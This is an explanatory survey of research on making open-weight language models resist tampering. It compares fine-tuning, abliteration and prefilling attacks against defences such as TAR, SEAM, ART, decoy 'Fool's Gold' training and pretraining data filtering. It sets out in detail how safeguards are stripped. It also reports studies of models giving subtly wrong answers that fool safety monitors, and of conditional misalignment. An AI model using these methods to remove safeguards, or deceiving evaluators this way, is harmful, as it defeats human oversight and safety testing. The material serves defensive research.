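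Shuffling also broke TAR in some runs. Both defences were sensitive to other details, such as which program ran the fine-tuning, small changes to its settings, and the format of the prompts in the final test.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a standard software library had overridden their random seeds, which made their first tests too favourable. The tests had used only data orderings already used to train TAR. In the first version of their paper, they claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the revised version, which is the source of the results in the table, they claim resistance to hundreds. With the error fixed, TAR's protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run by step 1,000.

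They also found that the data meant to preserve harmless knowledge contained hazardous text, which had left the first models vulnerable to certain prompts. They removed the text and trained new models.

### More attacks, with better settings

Qi and colleagues tested two defences, mostly with attacks similar to those the defences' designers had chosen. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, February 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

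For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than a tenth. The judge, StrongREJECT, scores each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

Every model had a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples that also contain a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. Preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave no sign that size offers protection.

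Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and ReFAT. Only TAR clearly lowered the worst-case score, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Vague or unconvincing replies score lower on StrongREJECT, so part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from the model being less capable.

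Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. None of the defences withstood the attacks. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. With settings tuned for this attack, the defence Booster, which penalises the progress an attacker would make in one simulated step, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and can limit what they do. It is of little use for open weights, because models with the tuned defences still scored at least 0.82 under the full attack.

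### Why protection wears off

In *A Few Steps Further* (May 2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues compared the training objectives of fifteen defences, including RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, and found that each protects the model against a limited kind of attacker.

Several defences train the model to keep refusing under any change to its weights or activations up to a certain size. Suppose that size is 1, and each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction. After about 100 steps, the total change exceeds the size the model was trained to withstand, and it may stop refusing. RepNoise removes the information in the activations at the time of release, but later training can build new activations. SEAM makes the harmful and ordinary gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but nothing keeps them opposed once the weights change.

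Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of the TAR defence against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. In a real attack, the attacker's loss plateaued for a while against each version, and for longer when the simulated attacks had been longer. A developer can make a model more resistant by using more computing, but the attacker can decide how long to train after seeing the finished model.

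To test the explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended with 0.528.

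"More harmful than at release" includes increases as small as 0.022. A defence called VAA kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness score below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model had much lower general ability than the undefended one from the start (0.425 against 0.664). In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less capable. Qwen3 defended with VAA, for instance, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.241, while its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. When Llama-2 was defended with a method called Vaccine, by contrast, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its general ability improved.

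The six defences did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, so for these the explanation rests on their objectives and on tests by others. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with one set of examples. They point out that three passes is a limited amount of training, so a defence that held in their test might fail in a longer one. But if defences fail when the attacker simply keeps fine-tuning, repeating the runs is unlikely to show that they hold.

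### A weight edit against fine-tuning defences

All of these defences assume that the attacker will train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) questions this assumption. The model already has much of the harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to edit its weights to stop it refusing.

SEAM and TAR versions of several models were trained and then attacked with abliteration, prefilling, and the two combined. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three public sets of harmful requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

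| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
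| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, as its design would suggest. Its trap works through the gradients that the attacker follows in training, and abliteration edits the weights without following gradients.

TAR did better, but the HarmBench figures need careful interpretation. Abliteration raised attack success only from 29% to 33%. This small rise is weak evidence of resistance because the model complied with 29% of requests without any attack. The 33% is also doubtful. In a separate comparison of larger and smaller searches, Kuo and colleagues report 77% for what they describe as the same full search on the same model and requests. They don't explain the difference. The higher figure fits their other results better, since ten randomly chosen edits succeeded on 59% of the requests.

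TAR's resistance also varied between model families. On BeaverTails, abliteration of models protected by TAR succeeded 16% of the time on a small Llama, 26% on a small Qwen and 76% on a small Gemma. As in *TamperBench*, the protection reduced general performance. TAR lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%.

These success rates favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 edits of each model and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, abliteration of SEAM succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests but only 8% of HarmBench ones. With five edited copies, the figures were 69% and 90%. An attacker can easily keep five copies, so the conclusion about SEAM still holds.

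The conclusion about TAR is less certain because Kuo and colleagues trained their own version. They used simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, instead of the original 64, to keep the model from refusing too many harmless requests. They also used TAR to protect refusals, which it does less well than some other tasks. A TAR model trained against 64-step attacks might resist abliteration better, but it might also lose more of its general ability.

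### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, a program computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It applies that edit to get the weights θ_edited, then updates the original weights to reduce

L = −a log L_harmful(θ_edited) + b L_refuse(θ)

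where a and b are positive constants. The first term is low when the edited model predicts harmful answers badly, and the second when the unedited model refuses. ReFAT also trains with the refusal direction missing, but it teaches the model to produce a refusal in that state, whereas ART makes harmful answers less likely.

Developers can add ART to another defence. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BeaverTails requests. The attack fine-tuned the model on 10% harmful and 90% harmless examples.

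| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| RepNoise | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART alone helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, but an attacker who chose the better attack would still succeed about two times in three.

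Kuo and colleagues summarise ART's benefit as a reduction in attack success of 10 to 20 percentage points. For abliteration alone, the reduction was 16 to 21 points on models that already had SEAM or TAR, and 34 to 44 points on models with neither. ART also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11% on a small Gemma model without other defences. The test may overstate ART's benefit, because the attack was much like the one used in its training, and nobody has yet tried the stronger optimised edits on it.

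The results for TAR also differ between the two tables. Abliteration of the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests in the first table and 83% in the second. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge for the second table, which may explain much of the gap. With a gap this large, neither percentage is very informative outside its own table.

### What a fair test needs

A test of tamper resistance should include at least fine-tuning, weight edits, prefilling, and combinations of these. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations, which takes much less effort than fine-tuning.

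Testers also have to develop each attack afresh on the defended model. A defence can move refusal to a new direction, so an edit based on the original model will miss it, as happened with DeepRefusal. Similarly, a fine-tuning learning rate that works well on the undefended model may work poorly on the defended one, so testers should search for settings separately on each model, with the same number of attempts. They should continue training well beyond the length the defence was built for and record results along the way. They should also put an undefended model through the same process, because a low score is little evidence that a defence works if the attack was too weak to break any model.

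Repeated runs matter because an attacker needs only one success. If an attack breaks a defence in one run out of five, a single test run has an 80% chance of missing this, and five runs still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Reporting only the average would also hide the problem, so testers should report the worst result and the number of runs.

General ability needs measuring both before the attack, to see how much the defence has reduced it, and afterwards, to see how capable a model the attacker ends up with. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability an attacked model could lose, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It would be unfair to count such a model as a successful attack, or to credit a defence that had itself caused such a loss.

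No test can cover every possible change to a model's weights, so Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent claim for TAR would be that it blocks recovery of most of the hazardous knowledge through 500 steps of the fine-tuning attacks tested. The claim would also include the drop in the model's score on other subjects, which is about a tenth when the knowledge removed is about cybersecurity and nearly a fifth when it is about biosecurity.

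## Can a model be trained to mislead whoever strips its refusals?

Most defences so far try to stop the attacker from getting an answer, but a well-chosen attack has usually got one anyway. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes the attack will succeed and trains the model so that, after someone removes its refusals, it gives fluent, confident answers that often contain a critical error.

The idea comes from computer security, where defenders plant decoy documents for intruders to steal, or store false passwords beside the real ones. Only some of the model's answers need to be wrong. If a large share of its instructions would fail and an attacker can't tell which, the attacker can't rely on any of them, because each attempt takes time and materials.

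Muhamed and colleagues protect refusal itself, using decoy directions to mislead the attacker's measurements. SEAM makes fine-tuning damage the whole model. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same goal by training the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests. With Fool's Gold, the edited model still works well, but its hazardous answers are inaccurate.

### Two behaviours in one set of weights

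To make the decoys, Russinovich removed the refusals from the original model and collected its answers to hazardous requests, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. The edited model then rewrote each answer, changing one critical element, such as a quantity or a temperature, while keeping the topic, tone and length.

Training then minimises

L = L_decoy(θ_edited) + L_refuse(θ) + 2 L_same(θ)

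θ is the weights that the developer will release, and θ_edited is the same weights with the refusal direction projected out. L_decoy is low when the edited model predicts the false answers well. L_refuse is low when the unedited model still gives its original refusals, and L_same is the KL divergence between the unedited model's answers to harmless requests and the original model's. The program re-estimates the refusal direction every 100 steps, so the simulated edit keeps up with the changing model.

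A small example shows how a model could refuse hazardous requests as released but answer them falsely once its refusals are removed. Suppose a hazardous request gives a topic signal t = 4 and a refusal component s = 8, and a neuron computes max(0, t − s). Its activation is 0 in the released model. The edit sets s to 0, so the activation becomes 4, and later layers can use it to switch to false answers. A harmless request with t = 0 gives 0 both before and after the edit. Nobody has shown that the trained models use this mechanism, but it needs only a topic signal that survives the edit. Zhao and colleagues found that models do represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

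In a second stage, the program attacks the current version of the model, samples 16 answers to each training request, and has another model judge them. It then trains the edited model to make the flawed answers more likely and the usable ones less likely. The program repeats this for up to eight rounds. Neither stage worked on its own.

The method doesn't try to erase what the model has learned, and any drop in scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge was within noise. An earlier attempt to overwrite such knowledge failed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that training models on synthetic documents full of false information about biological threats often raised their scores on a test of real knowledge of the subject.

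### The marker experiment

Russinovich tested the mechanism separately by training Qwen3-14B to begin its reply to certain prompts with the harmless marker "ABLITERATED!". One version learned the marker with the simulated edit in place, and the other learned it without the edit. Both were trained with the same two terms to keep their refusals and harmless answers fixed. He trained each version three times and tested it on 101 new prompts, using a freshly estimated edit. The table shows the average probability that a reply opened with the marker.

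| Marker training | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Under the simulated edit | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| In the normal state | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The real edit therefore switched on the behaviour learned under the simulated edit and switched off the behaviour learned in ordinary training. Perhaps ordinary training tied the marker to the refusal signal, which the edit then removed. The result was consistent across the three runs, and nearly all of the 0.55% came from one of them.

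This experiment is strong evidence that a weight edit can act as a trigger, at least in this model. It shows little about how well the decoys work, because producing a fixed word is much easier than producing a convincing error in an answer the model has never seen.

### Results on eight models

Russinovich applied the full method to eight models and ran a new attack on each defended model. He counted an attack only if it left a refusal rate of at most 20% and produced coherent, harmful answers. GPT-4.1 then judged the critical elements of each answer. An answer had a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table gives the percentage of answers with a fatal flaw, on hazardous requests not in the training data.

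| Model | Edited, no defence | Edited, with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |

He had set the criteria in advance. At least 40% of the edited model's answers had to contain a fatal flaw. The unedited model had to refuse at least 85% of harmful requests, lose no more than two points in arithmetic, and stay about as helpful on harmless requests. Seven models passed, though two only narrowly met the helpfulness criterion, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. After editing, 51% to 90% of the seven models' answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the undefended models.

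These requests were also used to help choose which version of each model to keep, which could make the results look better than they should. On requests not used for this choice, most of the rates were within five points of those in the table, but gpt-oss-20b's was nine points lower and Gemma's was seven points lower.

Standard measures of attack success would not detect the effect. On one set of 50 forbidden requests, the edited Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 on StrongREJECT with the defence and 0.79 without it, so the defended model's answers looked almost as useful. But GPT-4.1 found fatal flaws in 91% of the defended model's answers and 32% of the undefended model's.

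How far to trust GPT-4.1 is another matter. A weapons expert, who did not know which model had written what, relabelled a sample of the answers. The expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws that GPT-4.1 had reported, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers it had passed. If those error rates apply everywhere, a reported rate j corresponds to a true rate of

0.857 j + 0.404 (1 − j)

For Qwen3-14B, this correction lowers 89.9% to 81% and raises 18.6% to 49%, so the gain shrinks from 71 points to 32. Russinovich likewise estimates that the expert's labels roughly halve the gains. GPT-4.1 had missed most of the flaws in the undefended models' answers, so an ordinary model stripped of its refusals gives less reliable instructions than the automated scores suggest. The correction is rough because it relies on one expert, who could not decide on 39 of the 140 answers.

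### Asking the same question many times

An attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. Suppose someone asks a model 64 times for the oven temperature in a cake recipe, and 25 answers give the correct 180 degrees. The most common answer is right if the other 39 are scattered over many values, but wrong if all 39 give 140. Each decoy therefore falsifies a single element and repeats the same false value.

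Russinovich tested this by taking the most common value of each critical element over 64 answers, on 24 requests per model. This vote recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 75% on the undefended version. The rate was 25% on the defended Gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The 8.3% is two requests out of 24, with a 95% interval of 0% to 21%. All of these rates may be too low, since the test counted correct procedures as failures if they differed from its single reference procedure.

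Voting also misled the attacker in some cases. Russinovich tested it on a larger set of 74 requests, accepting only clear majorities. Qwen3-14B produced 15 accepted procedures, ten of which contained a false critical element. All 13 accepted procedures from Qwen3.5-27B were correct. He calls the recovery rate on Qwen3.5-27B an important failure of the defence, and claims only that the model's individual answers are unreliable.

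Someone who could check every proposed value but not supply missing ones could recover 41.7% of the procedures from Qwen3-14B. The rest were out of reach because some of their correct values never appeared in 64 answers. Attackers with real expertise would do better, and Russinovich says the defence's main claim does not cover people who already have the correct information.

### Ways round the decoys

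If an unprotected copy of the model is public, the attacker can edit that copy instead. Russinovich acknowledges this and proposes the method only for a model's first release. All eight of his test models were already public, so they stood in for future ones.

An attacker may also be able to correct some of the decoys using another company's model. In one test, he fine-tuned the edited Qwen3-14B on answers to 100 hazardous requests from an edited model of a different family, without checking whether the answers were correct. The share of answers with a fatal flaw fell from 83% to 30%, and the share of critical elements that the model stated correctly rose from 16% to 38%. An undefended model given the same training also reached 38%, so the correct values seem to have come mainly from the new answers. Fine-tuning on harmless text made the answers vaguer, and the share of correct elements stayed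 at 16%. The decoys are therefore most useful when a new model has dangerous knowledge that no unprotected model can supply.

A more basic gap is that jailbreak prompts don't trigger the decoys. On the unedited, defended Qwen3-14B, a set of jailbreaks reduced refusals to 1.7%, and only 18.6% of the answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as for the original model. Russinovich replies that this is deliberate, because decoys that appeared without an edit would change the released model's behaviour, and that ordinary safety training should handle jailbreaks. That fairly describes the method's purpose, but anyone who holds the weights can also write prompts, so the decoys added almost no protection to this model against the best available attack.

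Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, use a related idea against jailbreaks. They train a model to be more likely to give a useless answer than a usable one if its other defences fail, while still making both unlikely. In attacks on Qwen-3 8B, people rated how usable the harmful answers were on a scale from 0 to 4. The training lowered the average from 2.43 to 1.71 with one underlying defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with another. It did not help consistently when the attacker could optimise the model's input on a large set of usable harmful answers. The researchers warn that stronger defences can create a false sense of security.

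### The danger of wrong instructions

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. Changing a temperature, for example, could make a working synthesis release a toxic gas. In a check of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models had errors that might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich acknowledges he has not shown how to make decoys that reliably fail safely. He screened out hazardous decoys during training for only one model, and has released none of the defended models.

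Honest users of edited models, such as security testers, would get false answers too, and the errors spread beyond the subjects in the training data. On 200 requests for other kinds of harmful instructions, 41% of the defended Qwen3-14B's answers had a fatal flaw, against 8% without the defence. Russinovich sees this spread as a further disadvantage for attackers. The defence also reduced accuracy somewhat on harmless work. After the edit, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave the correct value in ordinary laboratory protocols 9.8 percentage points less often than the undefended one, though the average drop over seven models was 2.9 points.

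He answers that developers should warn users, in the model's documentation and through some mark of its origin, that altered copies may state falsehoods confidently. The warning would not defeat the defence, since an attacker who reads it still can't tell which answers are wrong. But it might not reach honest users, because most edited models circulate as repackaged copies, and whoever repackages one can leave the warning out.

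Training a model to give false and dangerous answers could also affect its other behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Decoy training also ties harmful falsehoods to one condition, so standard tests of the released model might miss a similar problem. Making the decoys subtle may not help, since *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice did.

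However, training mid-sized models on plausible but false reasoning led to little dishonesty on unrelated subjects, according to a LessWrong post, *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*. Russinovich measured errors, refusals and general ability, but did not test the edited models for wider misbehaviour, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Deceptive answers also make it harder for safety testers to find out what a model can do. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some leading models already respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, and these answers fooled every output monitor tested. A tester who stripped a defended model's refusals and checked a few of its answers might wrongly conclude that it lacked a dangerous ability.

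Testers with the weights can examine the activations instead. Given enough labelled examples, a simple classifier trained on the edited Qwen3-14B's activations scored a flawed answer as more suspect than a sound one about 97% of the time. Attackers could use the same classifier, but they would have to discard seven of every eight answers to filter out the flawed ones, and the classifier could not supply correct values that the model had left out.

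## Does removing the dangerous ability work better than guarding it?

A model trained to refuse or give decoy answers still holds the correct information, and someone who finds the right edit may be able to recover it. Developers could instead try to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. People could still remove its refusals, but they would gain little.

There are two main ways to make a model that lacks a dangerous ability. Data filtering removes documents on the dangerous subject from the training text, while unlearning removes the knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning is much cheaper for the developer, who can wait until tests reveal a dangerous ability before using it. Filtering requires the developer to decide in advance which subjects to exclude, then train the model from scratch.

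Neither method can make recovery impossible because, as Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The methods should therefore be compared by how much work they add for the attacker. In most tests so far, filtering has added more work than unlearning, but not very much for an attacker who already has suitable text to train on.

### Training a model that never learned

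For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to know little about biological threats. To measure this safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless expert knowledge.

Their filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove, so that a notice telling people to cover their coughs can stay even though it mentions pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version of the filter left out the classifier and removed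 every document with two or more blocklisted words, which made up 8.4% of the main training set.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP-Bio questions presented without the answer options, they did no better than guessing.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers, a defence added after training, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, presumably because those models had no hidden knowledge to bring back.

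These models contained less knowledge than current ones do. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions.

### What filtering leaves in place

A model that lacks a piece of information can still use it when someone supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions that non-experts could answer only after reading the abstract of a particular paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

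Filtering training data also seems to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but not harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without such facts.

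Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the tasks on which the model practised during reinforcement learning, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It kept the material on general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

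| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so the other changes in training added far more hacking ability than the filtering took away. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, and may have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

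The cuts may still have achieved Moonshot's goal of not extending what open-weight models can do in hacking. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, and the unfiltered version would have scored above it. But an attacker would hardly notice the difference, and the scores don't show how well the released model would do after someone fine-tuned it on the missing material.

NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by British and US government institutes. Moonshot therefore had good reason to work on the ability itself.

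### The price of putting the knowledge back

Withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is impressive compared with other defences, but running that many steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a single data-centre processor and costs roughly $50, and they conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The true cost may be somewhat higher, since the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one at the end of the attack. However, a longer run wouldn't cost much more, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves note that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

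O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be the main obstacle for attackers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless material. Collecting dangerous material might require expertise that most attackers lack. This protection is weaker where the missing data is easy to find, and it would largely disappear if someone published a good dataset.

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where data is plentiful. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data to make these models less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins.

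Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and this effect grew with the size of the model. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 on average for viral proteins and hardly changed for others. Most of that fall came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance but slightly reduced accuracy on non-viral proteins. It cost at most about $80 for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

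O'Brien (2026) has since become more pessimistic about filtering. The forum post, from autumn 2026, worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic, and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune the model or put the information in the prompt. The paper had played down attacks that use a search tool, on the grounds that a person who can find the information doesn't need the model. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake, because a capable model could help someone use dangerous documents they already have. Similarly, O'Brien knows how to code but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. The post also calls Moonshot's results "pretty weak".

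### Does a filtered model really learn more slowly?

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a sharper challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a filtered model may learn slowly because of how its weights happen to be scaled, not because of the missing information. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

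Their test uses function-preserving rewiring. An attention head decides how much one token should draw on another by computing

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

where x and y are the activations for the two tokens, and W_Q and W_K are grids of weights. Multiplying every entry of W_Q by a number α and dividing every entry of W_K by α leaves every score the same, so the model behaves exactly as before. But it changes how the model responds to training.

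Suppose the score is q × k, with q = k = 1, and training adjusts both numbers to raise it. The score rises with q at rate k and with k at rate q, so a step of size 0.01 changes both numbers to 1.01 and raises the score from 1 to about 1.02. A second model with q = 4 and k = 0.25 also has a score of 1, but the same step changes q to 4.0025 and k to 0.29, which raises the score to about 1.16. The two models have the same score at release, but one step raises the second model's score about eight times as much.

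Rosati and colleagues applied this to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the strictly filtered one and the unfiltered one. They rescaled a copy of the filtered model to learn faster and a copy of the unfiltered model to learn more slowly. They then fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates and kept 100 questions for testing. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Updates to first reach 60% in training (median) |
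|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rescaling erased the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions. It could also make an unfiltered model look more resistant than a filtered one, but an attacker could undo that protection by scaling the weights back.

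Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply" results from the scaling and that filtering may do little or nothing to prevent tampering. Their experiment is too narrow to support this. It used one optimiser, plain gradient descent, and the three runs differed only in the order of the questions. It also covered only 293 updates on multiple-choice questions, whereas the original attack fine-tuned the models on documents for up to 10,000 steps.

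The effect is also smaller on new questions than on training questions, which a model can partly memorise. On new questions, rescaling reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6.0. The researchers did not try to make the unfiltered model learn faster. An attacker might be able to, in which case filtering would still give some advantage.

Elsewhere in the paper they make a narrower claim, which is easier to defend: knowing that a model contains no information about a subject doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to learn it. Their simplest example is a model with one weight a. It receives an input X of either 1 or −1 and outputs aX, and the correct answer is always X. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

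L = ½ (a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always right. A guarantee would need to limit how fast training can proceed, as well as what the model knows at release.

Under plain gradient descent, rescaling by α has the same effect as dividing the learning rate for W_Q by α² and multiplying the learning rate for W_K by α². So an attack that uses a single learning rate for all weights may make a model look more resistant than it is.

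### Pushing the knowledge away during training

Filters make mistakes, and a model can learn some of a subject from documents that a filter rightly leaves in. One remedy is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did with medical content in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They compared this with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's activations on unwanted text towards a random vector and is meant to leave its other activations unchanged. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU model to match an ordinary model on medical text. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The advantage of filtering over RMU increased with model size.

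Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and use some of the removed documents as negative examples. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on the most medical quarter of those:

θ_new = θ + η g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on medical text, so adding it makes the model worse at predicting such text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

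| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, the required fine-tuning was 20 times as much with DETER as with filtering alone. DETER had little effect on the model's performance on general text but did some damage to its performance on biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep. The trend with size is encouraging because real models are far larger than the ones tested.

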